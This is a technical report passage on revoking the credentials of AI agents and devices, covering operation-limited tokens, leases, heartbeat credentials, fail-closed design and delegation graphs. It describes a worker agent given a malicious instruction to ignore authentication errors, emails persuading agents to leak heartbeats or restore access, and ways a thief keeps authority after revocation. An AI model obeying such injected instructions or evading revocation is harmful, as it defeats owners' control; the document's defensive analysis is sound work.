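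Some hardware lets a processor use an old copy of data for a while but makes it fetch a fresh copy at fixed points. Parakhin applies this idea to agents by giving each one a token that is good for n operations. After those operations, the agent must ask the issuer for another token, and the issuer refuses if the owner has revoked the agent.

After a revocation, an attacker who makes v calls a second with a token that lasts L seconds can still make up to v × L calls, so a faster program can do more damage. If the token is instead limited to n operations and he has already used k, he can make at most n − k more, however fast his program runs. At four calls a second, a one-hour token allows up to 14,400 calls, a five-minute token up to 1,200, and a 50-operation token up to 50.

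These figures exclude the time before the revocation, when the issuer still renews the thief's tokens. Between 10:00 and 10:21 he can make 5,040 calls, whichever of the three is used. Only a cap that renewal does not reset, such as a daily limit on messages or payments, reduces that number.

#### How strong the evidence is

Parakhin tested the idea in simulations, including one in which an agent updated customer records at 100 operations per time step after the issuer had revoked it. The agent made 6,000 unauthorised operations with a token that lasted 60 steps, 2,400 with periodic lookups, 500 with a notification that took five steps to arrive, and 50 with a 50-operation limit. Because the agent worked at a constant speed, these results follow directly from the formulas.

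In a simulated bank with ten slower agents acting at random, a 60-operation limit allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised operations, compared with 29.9 for expiring tokens and 14.9 for notification. In a third simulation, expiry allowed 184 times as many unauthorised operations as the operation limit did, but the token never expired because its lifetime was ten times the length of the simulation. Operation limits are therefore most useful against fast agents, and their benefit depends on the token lifetime they replace.

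The drawback is that the device must renew its token after every n operations. At four calls a second, a 50-operation token lasts 12.5 seconds, so the device must renew 288 times an hour. A laptop that answers 40 messages a day could work all day on one such token.

#### Making the limit hold

The limit of 50 depends on several details of the design.

- The verifier has to keep the count. In Parakhin's simulation each agent tracks its own remaining operations, and a thief who controls the agent could ignore that number.
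- All verifiers have to use the same count. If the mail service runs on eight servers with separate counters, each accepts 50 operations, and the thief gets 8 × 50 = 400. A shared counter restores the limit but adds a message to every request. The issuer could instead allow six operations at each server, 48 in total, though a device might then run out at one server while it still had operations left at the others.
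- The issuer should allow each device only one unfinished token per service. Otherwise, the thief could collect ten tokens before 10:21 and have 500 operations left.
- The token also needs an expiry time. Without one, the thief could save his 50 operations for next month, and the exposure window would stay open until then.

A count also treats all operations alike. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the 50 most harmful ones, and a single operation may delete a folder or empty an account, so payments still need their per-transaction and daily caps.

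### Choosing a method for each service

The owner can choose among these methods only when they control the verifier, because an outside mail service sets its own token lifetimes and delays. One solution is to put a gateway in front of the service that keeps the service's token and gives the laptop a credential that works only at the gateway. The gateway can refuse the laptop at 10:21, even if the mail service would take five minutes to do so, and it can keep a single count for each device. But the gateway stores the tokens for every service, as Drift did, and all five devices lose access if it fails.

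Parakhin recommends immediate notification for financial work, expiry for bulk updates, periodic lookups for analysis, and operation limits for fast agents. The table applies the same principle to the five devices but uses a lookup for every payment, because payments are so rare that the load is negligible. The home server needs a higher operation limit than the laptop because one night's backup may involve thousands of files.

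| Service | Method | When the laptop loses access | If the issuer is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Five-minute token, plus an event that names the device | Usually within seconds, and by 10:26 at the latest | Mail works for up to five minutes | A thief can use the mailbox to reset other passwords |
| Files | Token for 50 operations or five minutes, whichever ends first | After at most 50 operations, and by 10:26 at the latest | File access works until the token runs out | A program can copy thousands of files within minutes |
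| Calendar | One-hour token, plus a status list fetched every ten minutes | By 10:31 | The calendar works for up to an hour | Misuse does less harm, and the tablet depends on it |
| Payments | Lookup for every payment, with no remembered answers, plus a daily cap | At 10:21 | The gateway refuses all payments | Payments are few and hard to reverse |

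## Revoking a device when the network is down

Suppose the internet connection at the owner's house fails at 10:15. The file service runs on a machine in the house and still works over the home Wi-Fi, but the issuer, in a data centre, can no longer reach it. At 10:21 the owner uses the phone to suspend the laptop. The thief has found the Wi-Fi password on the laptop's disk, and at 10:30 he parks outside the house and requests the owner's folders from the file service.

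The file service has only the thief's request and whatever it stored before 10:15. It would have the same information if the owner still held the laptop and had revoked nothing, so it has to give the same answer in both cases. If it accepts the request, it serves the thief, but if it refuses, it would also refuse the owner. *Complete CALM* restates the general result, Gilbert and Lynch's theorem that during a network partition, no system can keep both sides answering requests and also keep their answers consistent.

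The proof in *Complete CALM* (2026) covers every possible design, so a better notification method cannot remove the limit.

A designer can still make authority expire unless somebody renews it, so that the laptop loses access when no renewal arrives. The five-minute tokens from the last section already work this way, so the file service refuses the thief at 10:30. The home server cannot renew its token either, so its backups stop by 10:20.

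### Leases

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, developed this idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files. A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. In their example, a workstation fetches a program from a file server with a ten-second lease. Until the lease expires, it can run its local copy without asking the server. If somebody wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If one of them is unreachable, the server waits for that lease to expire before installing the new version.

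Waiting also helps with revocation. If tokens expire after five minutes and the clocks are accurate, the owner can be sure at 10:26 that the file service refuses the laptop, even though the service is still cut off.

The holder has to treat the lease as slightly shorter than the server does, because the message takes time to arrive and the two clocks may differ:

holder's term = server's term − travel time − 2 × processing time − clock allowance

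The holder of a ten-second lease can use it for 8.89 seconds if a message takes 100 milliseconds to travel, each end takes 5 milliseconds to process it, and one second is allowed for clock error. Short leases need not create much traffic. In Gray and Cheriton's model of one file system, ten-second leases cut the messages needed for checking copies by 90%, compared with checking on every read.

An honest device stops using a lease when it expires, but a thief's laptop might not, so the verifier has to enforce the expiry. If the device is honest, its own check is still useful for things that no outside verifier controls, such as its camera. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026), a design for agents on supercomputers, gives each machine a separate lease. The machine counts from when it sent its renewal request and subtracts a margin, so it stops before the lease expires on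 any coordinator.

### How heartbeat credentials work

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a scheme (HBHC) that shortens the wait to seconds. A parent agent regularly sends out a small signed message called a heartbeat, and its child agents can use services only while they have a recent one. The issuer could be the parent and each of the five devices a child.

1. **Deriving keys.** The parent starts with one secret key. From it, the parent derives a key for signing heartbeats and another for creating its children's keys. It combines the latter with the laptop's name to produce the laptop's secret key. The laptop's credential also contains a binding, which is a fingerprint of the parent's public heartbeat key and the laptop's name.
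2. **Sending a heartbeat.** The parent divides time into numbered epochs of, say, ten seconds. In each epoch it signs a fingerprint of its public heartbeat key and the epoch number, and sends the result to its children. The message is about 168 bytes long.
3. **Making a proof.** The file service sends the laptop a random number. The laptop signs that number together with the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature. It sends the service its own signature, its credential, the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature.
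4. **Checking the proof.** The service checks that the heartbeat is at most three epochs old, that the parent signed it, that the binding matches the parent and the laptop's name, and that the laptop's signature matches its credential.

The service needs only its clock and a copy of the parent's public heartbeat key, stored before the partition. The children still need a way to receive heartbeats.

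A builder should add two checks to the published algorithm. In one, the service must verify the issuer's signature on the credential, because anyone can calculate the binding from public information. Otherwise, a thief could write a credential for his own key. Deochake's version for OAuth includes this check.

The algorithm as printed also rejects heartbeats that are too old but not ones from future epochs, although Deochake reports that the tested software rejects both. A parent can signal its children to shut down by sending a heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number. If the software accepts heartbeats from future epochs, a thief could present that shutdown message as a heartbeat that never expires.

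#### The longest delay

Suppose the parent sends a heartbeat at 10:21:00, at the start of an epoch, and the owner stops the parent immediately afterwards. The service accepts the heartbeat during that epoch and the next three, so the children lose access at 10:21:40. If the owner stops the parent at 10:21:09 instead, they still lose access at 10:21:40, only 31 seconds later. A service whose clock is one second slow accepts the heartbeat until 10:21:41. The longest delay is therefore:

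maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds

Deochake points out that this excludes the time before anyone notices the problem. The stolen laptop's exposure window would be 21 minutes and 41 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for a five-minute token.

### What the tests measured

Deochake tested the scheme by stopping a parent and recording when services refused its descendants.

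| Test | Result | Stated bound |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats every 2 seconds | Access ended after 7.8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Heartbeats every 10 seconds | Access ended after 39.2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Three-level hierarchy | The grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 49 agents on four levels | All 48 descendants lost access within 16.0 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Five workers using GPT-4o-mini | 48 calls in 11.9 seconds, then none | 20 seconds |

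The paper reports the 8.16-second result as a pass, although it is slightly over the bound. In hierarchies like this one, the service must check a signature for every level, but the published algorithm includes the check for only one parent.

Deochake also ran the five-worker test with one-hour OAuth tokens. After the shutdown, the workers with these tokens made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test, and they could have continued for most of an hour. The workers using heartbeats also made about four calls a second, so heartbeats reduced the damage only by ending access sooner.

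Deochake's headline 90-fold improvement comes from dividing one hour by 40 seconds, but the improvement over a five-minute token is 7.5-fold.

In another test, a worker received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only a software filter on the agent's behaviour, the worker made 20 calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, it made ten attempts after the last heartbeat expired, and all ten failed, as one would expect from a check outside the agent.

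Deochake, who works for the security company SentinelOne, ran these tests largely on one Apple workstation and simulated the long-distance connections. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) states that the scheme bounds the delay only under its assumptions about timing and keys. The tests are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed in a controlled setting, but weaker evidence of how it would work in a household with unreliable Wi-Fi.

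#### Lost heartbeats

Lost heartbeats can cause a service to refuse a device that nobody has revoked. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 epochs, giving each heartbeat a 10% chance of being lost, and services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. Deochake explains the low rate by noting that a child must miss four heartbeats in a row. The probability of that is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, but the simulated rate is 15 times as high.

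The likely reason is the start of the simulation, when a child that misses its first heartbeat has no older one to use. The expected number of refusals per child is 0.1 + 0.1² + 0.1³ for the first three epochs, plus 97 × 0.1⁴ for the rest. That comes to about 0.12 refusals in 100 requests, or 0.12%. The same calculation gives 0.40% at a 20% loss rate and 1.20% at 30%, close to the simulated 0.39% and 1.24%. This explanation is my inference, not Deochake's. If it is right, devices that have just started or woken up are the most likely to be refused by mistake.

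Real heartbeat losses also come in bursts. With ten-second heartbeats and a 30-second maximum age, a one-minute restart of the issuer would stop all five devices. The parent can prepare for a planned restart by signing heartbeats in advance, but signing six extra ones would also let a revoked device continue for another minute. Deochake suggests replacing the heartbeat key to cancel such heartbeats early, but this cannot help at a service that cannot receive the new key.

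### Can the scheme revoke one device?

All the tests in the table stop a parent, and with it every child. To revoke only one child, Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child and keep sending them to the others. The analysis that follows is this report's own and is based on the published algorithms, not on a test of the software.

The weakness is that a heartbeat names the parent but no child. Suppose the issuer stops sending heartbeats to the laptop at 10:21. By 10:21:40 the laptop's last one is too old. At 10:25 the thief obtains a copy of the tablet's current heartbeat and uses the laptop to make a new proof:

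- The heartbeat is recent, because the issuer has just sent it to the tablet.
- The issuer's signature on it is valid.
- The binding matches, because it comes from the laptop's own credential.
- The laptop's signature is valid, because the thief has the laptop's key.

The service accepts the proof, and the thief can repeat this as long as he keeps getting copies of the heartbeats. Deochake allows devices to forward heartbeats to one another, so the tablet may send one to the laptop if it has not received notice of the exclusion. Every proof also contains the heartbeat's signature and epoch number, so a compromised service can collect both. A malicious email might persuade the phone's agent to pass on a heartbeat.

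Encrypting heartbeats for each child would make copying harder, but any compromised sibling or service could still leak them. The paper's appendices do not address copying. In the partition test, a child lost access after receiving no new heartbeats, but it had no sibling to copy them from. If a child key is stolen, Deochake's remedy is to revoke the parent, which would stop all five of the owner's devices.

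Gray and Cheriton's leases avoid this problem in a similar situation. Their server can regularly send all its clients one message that extends many leases on common files. To let one lease lapse, the server leaves it out of the message. A copy of the message can't extend that lease, because the message extends only the leases it covers.

#### Keys that the parent can calculate

The parent can also calculate every child's secret key, because it created those keys. An intruder who obtains the issuer's main secret could sign requests as any device, and the services' logs would record the wrong sender. This arrangement breaks the enrolment rule that a device's private key never leaves the device.

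Deochake assumes that secure hardware protects the parent's heartbeat key. But the parent derives that key from its main secret, so the hardware must protect the main secret too. If the main secret is stored in an ordinary file, an intruder can copy it and calculate the heartbeat key.

#### Repairs and their cost

Three changes would make the scheme suitable for revoking one device.

**Each device has its own heartbeat.** The parent adds the child's name to the fingerprint it signs, and the service checks that this name matches the credential, so the laptop can't use the tablet's heartbeat. *Distributed Authorization in Vanadium* (2016) describes a similar arrangement in an earlier system. A credential in that system can require a fresh proof from a separate service, which stops issuing proofs once somebody revokes the credential.

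The parent can instead keep sending one heartbeat to everyone and include a list of excluded children in the signed message. The service refuses any child on the list. The list has to be part of the heartbeat because, as Bui and Aura point out, the sender of a request chooses what to present and can leave out information that would count against it. If the list were a separate message, the thief would not send it.

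**Each device generates its own key**, as in the enrolment steps described earlier, so the issuer can revoke the device but cannot sign as it. This change is needed alongside either of the other two, which deal only with copied heartbeats.

The overhead estimates in the table are based on Deochake's measurement of 0.052 milliseconds to generate a heartbeat, assuming a heartbeat every ten seconds and an exclusion list with one bit per device.

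| Repair | Five devices | 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat for each device | 0.26 milliseconds of computing every 10 seconds | 0.52 seconds of computing every 10 seconds |
| Signed exclusion list | 1 extra byte per heartbeat and request | 1,250 extra bytes per heartbeat and request |
| Independent keys | One new key and one signed credential per device | The same per device |

For five devices, separate heartbeats and independent keys are the simplest combination. The laptop loses access within 41 seconds of its last heartbeat, and the other four devices keep theirs. This is close to an ordinary token that the issuer renews every ten seconds, so builders who already use short-lived, key-bound tokens may get most of the benefit by shortening the tokens' lifetime. Large groups may prefer the exclusion list, because the parent can still broadcast one message for devices to forward.

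None of these repairs stops work that a service has already accepted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may have used a credential to create another token or start a job that no longer depends on that credential. The next two sections cover those cases.

### Clock errors

A service that checks expiry offline depends on its clock. If the clock is slow, heartbeats look newer than they are and a revoked device keeps its access for longer. When Deochake set a service's clock back by 30 seconds, access ended after 70 seconds instead of 40. If the clock is fast, the service may refuse devices that nobody has revoked. Gray and Cheriton likewise identify a danger for leases when the holder's clock is slow or the server's clock is fast.

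Without correction, an ordinary computer clock drifts by up to about 1.7 seconds a day. At that rate, the one-second allowance in the 41-second bound covers about 14 hours of drift. A file service that may be offline for a week needs an allowance of about 12 seconds.

Attackers may also interfere with the time signal that corrects the clock. In *Secure Timeliness*, Yahalom (1994) warned that relying on closely synchronised clocks can create security flaws, and found that some login protocols could avoid this reliance by exchanging a few more messages, with little overhead. A service cut off from the issuer cannot exchange those messages, so it should at least reject any network message that would set its clock back.

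*Capabilities for Distributed Authorization in Information-Centric Networking* (2023) notes that validity periods may be unusable on newly installed household devices whose clocks have not yet synchronised. For such cases, Deochake tested numbered heartbeats. The service remembers the last number it accepted and accepts only a higher one, up to a fixed distance ahead. With a distance of three and a heartbeat every ten seconds, Deochake gives a limit of 30 seconds if messages arrive in order.

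However, the numbers show only the order of heartbeats, not how much time has passed. Suppose the service last accepted heartbeat 100, and the thief has saved heartbeat 101 without using it. If the service receives nothing newer, he could present it a week later and the service would still accept its number. The service therefore also needs a way to measure elapsed time, such as a timer that starts when it accepts a heartbeat and blocks all further requests if no newer one arrives before the timer runs out.

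Software errors can let an expired lease take effect even when the clock is right. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) examined a program that read the clock once to check that a lease was still valid and again to calculate the time left. If the program paused between the two readings and the lease expired, the calculation gave a negative number, which the program treated as a huge positive one, and it activated the expired lease. The fix is to read the clock once and compare the times before subtracting. Builders should also check that their timer keeps running while a machine sleeps, because some stop.

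### Failing closed and failing open

When the last heartbeat expires, the service has to fail closed or fail open. HBHC fails closed, as does *Ethical Hyper-Velocity*, a design that blocks all actions by an agent that has been out of contact with its authority for too long.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker can exploit this rule to halt every agent in the affected area by jamming the network or misdirecting traffic. It recommends several independent routes to the authority. The owner could use a mobile connection as a backup for the home internet.

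During an outage, a second source of heartbeats inside the house would keep the home server's backups going, but it could not receive the owner's revocation, so it would also keep renewing a revoked device.

Ordinary faults can have the same effect as an attack. On June 12, 2025, a policy change triggered a fault in a Google Cloud component that checks requests against customers' quotas, and requests to many Google services failed, according to the incident report quoted by Willison (2025). Google said it would redesign the component to let requests through when a check fails, according to the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer. That is reasonable for quotas, because failing open usually just lets some customers exceed their limits, but a revocation check that fails open lets a thief in.

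Windows' remote login feature can fail open with no deadline. heise online's *Windows log-in possible via RDP with revoked passwords* describes a researcher's finding that the feature can keep accepting an old password after the user changes it. Microsoft regards this as a design decision and, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft RDP apparently lets you log in with expired passwords*, wants at least one account to be able to log in "no matter how long a system has been offline". This keeps owners from being locked out, but it can also let in someone else who has the old password.

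A grace period is a compromise between the two. The service accepts an expired heartbeat for a fixed extra time, and the bound grows by the same amount. Three extra intervals of ten seconds would raise it from 41 to 71 seconds. The owner can also limit a grace period to low-risk actions. During an outage, for example, the file service could let the home server add backups but not read or delete old ones. A thief with the server's key could then fill the disk but not steal or erase the files.

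### Settings for three kinds of device

The right settings depend on how much harm a revoked device could do in the extra time, and how much harm an interruption would cause. The table lists suggested starting points for the phone, the home server and a heating controller that the owner might add, assuming a separate heartbeat for each device and a clock error of one second.

| Device | Heartbeat interval | Maximum age | Longest delay after revocation | When heartbeats stop |
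|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 41 seconds | Requests fail until the phone gets a new heartbeat |
| Home server | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 5 minutes 31 seconds | Backups pause and resume later |
| Heating controller | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 minutes 1 second | The agent loses control, and the controller holds a safe temperature |

A sleeping phone misses heartbeats, but it needs one only when it makes a request. It can fetch a fresh heartbeat when it wakes, so its heartbeats do not need a longer maximum age. If the fetch fails, the phone should retry, because it has no older heartbeat it can use. The phone would be a bad choice as the parent, because the other devices would lose access whenever it slept or ran out of battery.

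The home server is always on, and a late backup does little harm. A five-minute maximum age lets the server keep working through a router restart. Longer outages stop it, unless the owner allows the limited backup access described above. A server that could delete files or send payments should have the same short limit as the phone.

Refusing every action can be dangerous when a device has a physical function. If the heating shuts down in winter because the internet is out, the pipes may freeze. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity* names medical monitoring and electricity grid control as cases where its rule prioritizes blocking outdated permissions over continued operation.

 

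Under the strict halt that *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* prescribes, an agent watching a patient could not send an alarm while it was cut off.

The designer can avoid much of this harm by keeping the basic function independent of the agent. The heating controller rejects the agent's commands once the heartbeat expires, but a thermostat inside it keeps the house at, say, 16°C, and anyone in the house can adjust it by hand. A patient monitor can keep measuring and sound its own alarm at the bedside. The thermostat must also limit what the agent can do while the heartbeat is valid, because a thief has up to 11 minutes after the revocation to send commands. If a power cut resets the controller's clock, the controller should reject the agent's commands until the clock is correct again, while the thermostat keeps working.

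## Deciding which delegated permissions end with the device

Once every service refuses the laptop, the owner still has to decide what happens to the permissions it passed on. Some of them went to helpers, which are smaller agents that each do one job. Suppose the phone and the laptop can both read the calendar and have shared that permission as follows:

```
              issuer
             /      \
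         phone      laptop
             \      /    \
            scheduler    travel planner
                |
         reminders helper
```

Each line is a grant, from the upper name to the lower one. The scheduler, which looks for free times, has one grant from the phone and one from the laptop. The travel planner has a grant from the laptop only. When the owner revokes the laptop, the issuer could choose any of three targets:

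| Target | Loses calendar access | Keeps calendar access |
|---|---|---|
| The device alone | Laptop | Phone, scheduler, reminders helper, travel planner |
| Everything below the device | Laptop, scheduler, reminders helper, travel planner | Phone |
| Only what loses its last valid path | Laptop, travel planner | Phone, scheduler, reminders helper |

A valid path is a chain of unrevoked grants that starts at the issuer. Each permission needs its own graph. For example, if the laptop had also granted the scheduler access to the owner's files, that access should end when the laptop's authority is revoked, because the phone has no file access to grant.

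### Matching the target to the reason

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three choices, which give eight combinations:

- A local revocation affects only the recipient. A global one also affects those who got their access through that recipient.
- A weak revocation leaves other parties' grants to the same recipient in place. A strong one overrides them if those parties got their own authority from the revoker.
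- A revocation can delete a grant, which leaves others free to make the same grant again, or it can add a ban that blocks new grants until somebody lifts it.

A revocation is local if it affects only the device, and global if it also ends permissions that the device delegated, directly or through others. A global revocation is weak if it ends only the delegated permissions that have no other delegation path left, and strong if it ends all of them.

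The right choice depends on why the owner is revoking the device. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, compare an employee who moves to another post with a user who has abused their rights. The permissions the employee gave to others should stay, but those the abuser gave should be revoked. Bui and Aura describe a teacher, Alice, who hands an online course to Bob by making him an administrator. Bob adds his assistant Carol, and Carol later removes Alice. Bob and Carol should keep their roles, although both roles trace back to Alice.

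Like Alice, an owner who replaces an old laptop can revoke the laptop without revoking the permissions it delegated. The issuer then has to grant the travel planner access directly, because a verifier that checks the whole delegation chain would otherwise find the revoked laptop in it and reject the planner.

Under Hagström and colleagues' definitions, a strong cascade can have odd results that depend on the order of two actions, as Cramer and Casini show in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*. Suppose the issuer has given calendar access to the laptop and the tablet separately. If the laptop also grants it to the tablet and the owner then makes a strong, global revocation of the laptop, the tablet loses its access altogether. The tablet keeps its access if the revocation comes first.

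A thief could exploit this by using the laptop to grant calendar access to the tablet and the phone, which already have it. When the owner revoked the laptop, the cascade would cut off those devices too. To prevent this, a grant should take effect only after the recipient accepts it, and the owner's devices should refuse grants they don't need.

Banning a stolen laptop is useful because a malicious email might otherwise persuade the phone's agent to restore the laptop's access. But bans can make access hard to calculate. Cramer and colleagues prove that if any member can issue bans, and members earlier in a chain overrule later ones, deciding who has access is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast for every large case. If only the issuer can ban devices, it can simply leave banned devices out of the graph.

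### Keeping a record of every grant

The issuer must store the grants themselves to find which helpers have lost their last path. A list of current access would include the scheduler whether or not the phone had ever made its grant. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that many sets of grants can give everyone the same access today but require different decisions after the same revocation.

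The record of grants can be small. With N recipients, storing one bit for each possible grant takes N² bits per permission, or 25 bits for the phone, laptop and three helpers. A practical system also stores signatures and times, but a household still has no reason to discard grant records to save space.

Ordinary software should decide which permissions end with the device, not a language model working from its notes. Choi and colleagues gave four models pairs of cases that looked the same before a revocation but had opposite correct answers after it. With short extracts from the event history, the models got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs. When the researchers also supplied the correct decision, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right. An extract can leave out the grant that matters, so some errors were unavoidable. But in a separate test, models gave wrong answers even when the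 records contained enough information.

The issuer should also cancel the laptop's outgoing grants instead of leaving them inactive in the record. In one of the systems that Choi and colleagues analyse, such grants become active again if the device regains its access. Bui and Aura describe the same problem with certificates, where replacing one revoked certificate can make the rest of the old chain valid again. If the owner readmitted the laptop under its old key, anyone who had received a grant from the thief could get their access back.

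### How VERA finds who has lost access

VERA, short for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, is a method for withdrawing a single grant without cutting off agents that have another source of authority. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent the grants as a graph G, in which each agent is a node and each signed grant is an edge. The set reach(G) contains every node with a path from a trusted starting point, in this case the issuer. If the owner withdraws edge e, the nodes that should lose access are:

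reach(G) minus reach(G without e)

To revoke the laptop's calendar access, the owner withdraws the issuer's grant to it, and the software makes two searches:

1. It starts at the issuer and follows every grant. It reaches the phone, laptop, scheduler, reminders helper and travel planner.
2. It searches again without the grant to the laptop. It reaches the phone, scheduler and reminders helper.
3. It subtracts the second set from the first, which leaves the laptop and travel planner.

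The work grows in proportion to the number of nodes and grants. For a generated graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation took about two milliseconds.

The method can also withdraw only the laptop's grant to the scheduler. The second search then still reaches the scheduler through the phone, so no agent loses access. A cascade that starts at the scheduler would cut off both the scheduler and the reminders helper.

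VERA covers only permissions for which one valid path is enough. A payment helper that needs approval from both the phone and the laptop has to stop when either approval ends, even though a search would still find a path to it. For such cases, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes that the system list every sufficient set of sources for each permission and note which set the helper is using now. The scheduler can rely on either device, so the system lists the phone and the laptop as separate sets for it, but lists them together as one set for the payment helper.

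When the owner revokes a stolen laptop's authority, a scheduler that was relying on that authority must explicitly switch to the phone's grant before it continues. Otherwise, the scheduler might finish a request from the thief under the phone's authority.

#### What a verifier checks

If the helpers belong to several companies, a calendar service may not trust one company's list of who has lost access. VERA therefore attaches evidence to the list, and the service makes four checks:

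- Every grant and revocation in the evidence has a valid signature from a key that the service already trusts.
- Each agent that keeps its access has an unrevoked path. For the scheduler, this runs from the issuer through the phone.
- Each agent that loses its access has a signed list of all the grants it has accepted. Any unrevoked grant on that list must come from another agent that is also losing access. The travel planner's list contains only the grant from the laptop.
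- The two groups do not overlap, and together they match a signed list of every agent that had access.

The third check stops a sender from hiding the phone's grant to make the scheduler look cut off. In a test, the prototype rejected all 40 proofs forged this way. The fourth check stops a sender from leaving an agent out of both groups.

Checking the evidence for 1,000 agents took about 0.23 seconds, and the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph. A household whose services trust its issuer can skip the evidence and use the issuer's list. Liu and colleagues do not cover how revocations reach a service, so the result is correct only for the revocations the service has received.

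### Two revocations that remove a shared helper

Suppose the owner stops using the scheduler and withdraws both of its grants at the same time, and the issuer sends the two requests to different servers. One server removes the phone's grant from the original graph and still finds a path through the laptop, while the other removes the laptop's grant and finds a path through the phone, so both report that nobody loses access. If the issuer simply combines the two results, the scheduler and reminders helper keep reading the calendar even though no valid path remains.

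The solution is to remove all the withdrawn grants and then search once. That search reaches only the phone, laptop and travel planner, so the scheduler and reminders helper lose their access. Handling the requests one at a time also works if the second search uses the graph as it stands after the first request.

Liu and colleagues tested the shortcut on 39,991 sets of two to four grants to the same agent, using random graphs with many shared agents. Combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. The researchers treat this as evidence of a flaw, not an estimate of how often it occurs in practice. The flaw is most likely to matter when someone withdraws several related grants at once, for instance when both the phone and the laptop are compromised.

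### What the replay study shows

Liu and colleagues also tested the method on agent programs they ran in LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of a workflow and an input 20 times each and extracted 2,000 signed grants from the 500 traces. They then withdrew grants and compared VERA's target with those of simpler methods.

In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had grants from more than one source. The researchers selected 320 withdrawals in which the agent also had a grant from another source. In all 320, VERA's target left the agent's access in place, whereas a cascade removed it.

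This result follows from the definitions, because a cascade always removes the recipient of the withdrawn grant and VERA always keeps a recipient that has another valid path. The test does show that the software can build the graph correctly from a running program. The repeated runs were deterministic, so the 320 cases are presumably 16 different withdrawals, each counted 20 times.

A cascade limited to one organisation's records instead missed some agents. It gave the correct target in 49% of 1,960 withdrawals and missed agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed into another organisation. In the calendar example, the travel planner might pass its access to an airline's agent. If the owner's issuer has no record of that grant, it cannot find the airline's agent by searching its own graph.

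The study cannot show how common shared helpers are, because the researchers wrote the workflows. Eighteen of the 25 combinations were variations on one customer-support design, so a different design could have produced many more shared helpers or none. The 500 runs do not make the sample more varied.

Liu and colleagues looked for outside evidence in the code of 28 LangGraph applications by other developers. They extracted 47 graphs, 31 of which had a node with more than one source. But these graphs show only which step can follow another, so two branches that lead to the same step may not each give it a permission. The method also requires graphs without loops, and only 18 of the graphs met that requirement. The code doesn't record which permissions people later withdrew, so estimating how often a cascade cuts off a useful helper would require logs from systems in everyday use.

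### When a thief has signed the grants

VERA's search follows every correctly signed grant, including one a thief signed with a stolen key. Liu and colleagues do not try to handle participants that sign conflicting evidence. For a compromised key, they consider revoking everything the agent holds more suitable than withdrawing one grant.

Suppose the laptop can sign grants itself. Between 10:00 and 10:21, the thief does three things:

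- At 10:10 he signs a grant that lets his own machine read the calendar.
- He dates the grant 9:40, so that it appears to come from before the theft.
- At 10:12 he uses the laptop to ask the scheduler to share the calendar with his machine. The scheduler normally takes requests from the laptop, so it signs a grant too.

The owner then revokes the laptop. VERA's second search no longer goes through the laptop, but it still reaches the thief's machine through the phone and the scheduler, so the thief keeps his access. Banning the laptop doesn't help either, because the remaining path doesn't include it.

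#### Setting a cut-off time

To remove the thief's machine, the issuer needs to know which grants came after the theft, and a shared log like Bui and Aura's can show this. If services accept only grants that the issuer has logged, the thief's grant has an entry at 10:10, whatever date he wrote on it. Cancelling every grant logged after the theft is simpler than settling backdated revocations between administrators, because the issuer doesn't have to decide which administrator prevails.

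The following procedure combines such a log with VERA's search. It is a suggested design that nobody has tested.

1. The issuer bans the laptop and stops accepting new grants from anything below it. Otherwise, the thief could add grants while the issuer is searching.
2. The owner chooses the last time at which the laptop was certainly safe, in this case 10:00.
3. The issuer cancels every grant logged after 10:00 that came from the laptop or anything below it. This removes both grants to the thief's machine.
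4. The issuer searches the remaining graph without the laptop. The scheduler and reminders helper keep their access through the phone.
5. The issuer shows the owner the grants that the laptop made before 10:00. The owner can have the issuer replace the useful ones with direct grants, such as the travel planner's calendar access and the cloud machine's permission to read the receipts.

| Recipient | Device alone | Everything below | Last valid path | Cut-off at 10:00 |
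|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler and reminders helper | Keep access | Lose access | Keep access | Keep access |
| Travel planner | Keeps access | Loses access | Loses access | Keeps access if the owner confirms |
| Thief's machine | Keeps access | Loses access | Keeps access | Loses access |

The procedure also cancels some legitimate grants. If the phone had asked the scheduler at 10:15 to share the calendar with a colleague's agent, the owner would have to approve that grant again. The same applies to a grant that the laptop signed offline before the theft if the grant reached the log only after the theft.

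Revoking every grant that traces back to the laptop can also miss one that the thief caused. If the thief uses the laptop to send the phone's agent a misleading message and the phone then makes a grant, that grant traces back to the phone. The owner should therefore review every grant that any device made after the cut-off. The scheduler may still have the thief's instructions in its memory, so it should not be able to make new grants until the owner has checked it.

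#### When to prefer the cut-off

An owner who is just tidying up permissions has no reason to suspect the remaining paths, so VERA's target is the better choice. After a theft, any path created since the cut-off could be the thief's. Let p be the probability that it is, L the loss if the thief keeps his access, and D the cost of interrupting an honest helper. Cancelling the grant is better when:

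p × L > (1 − p) × D

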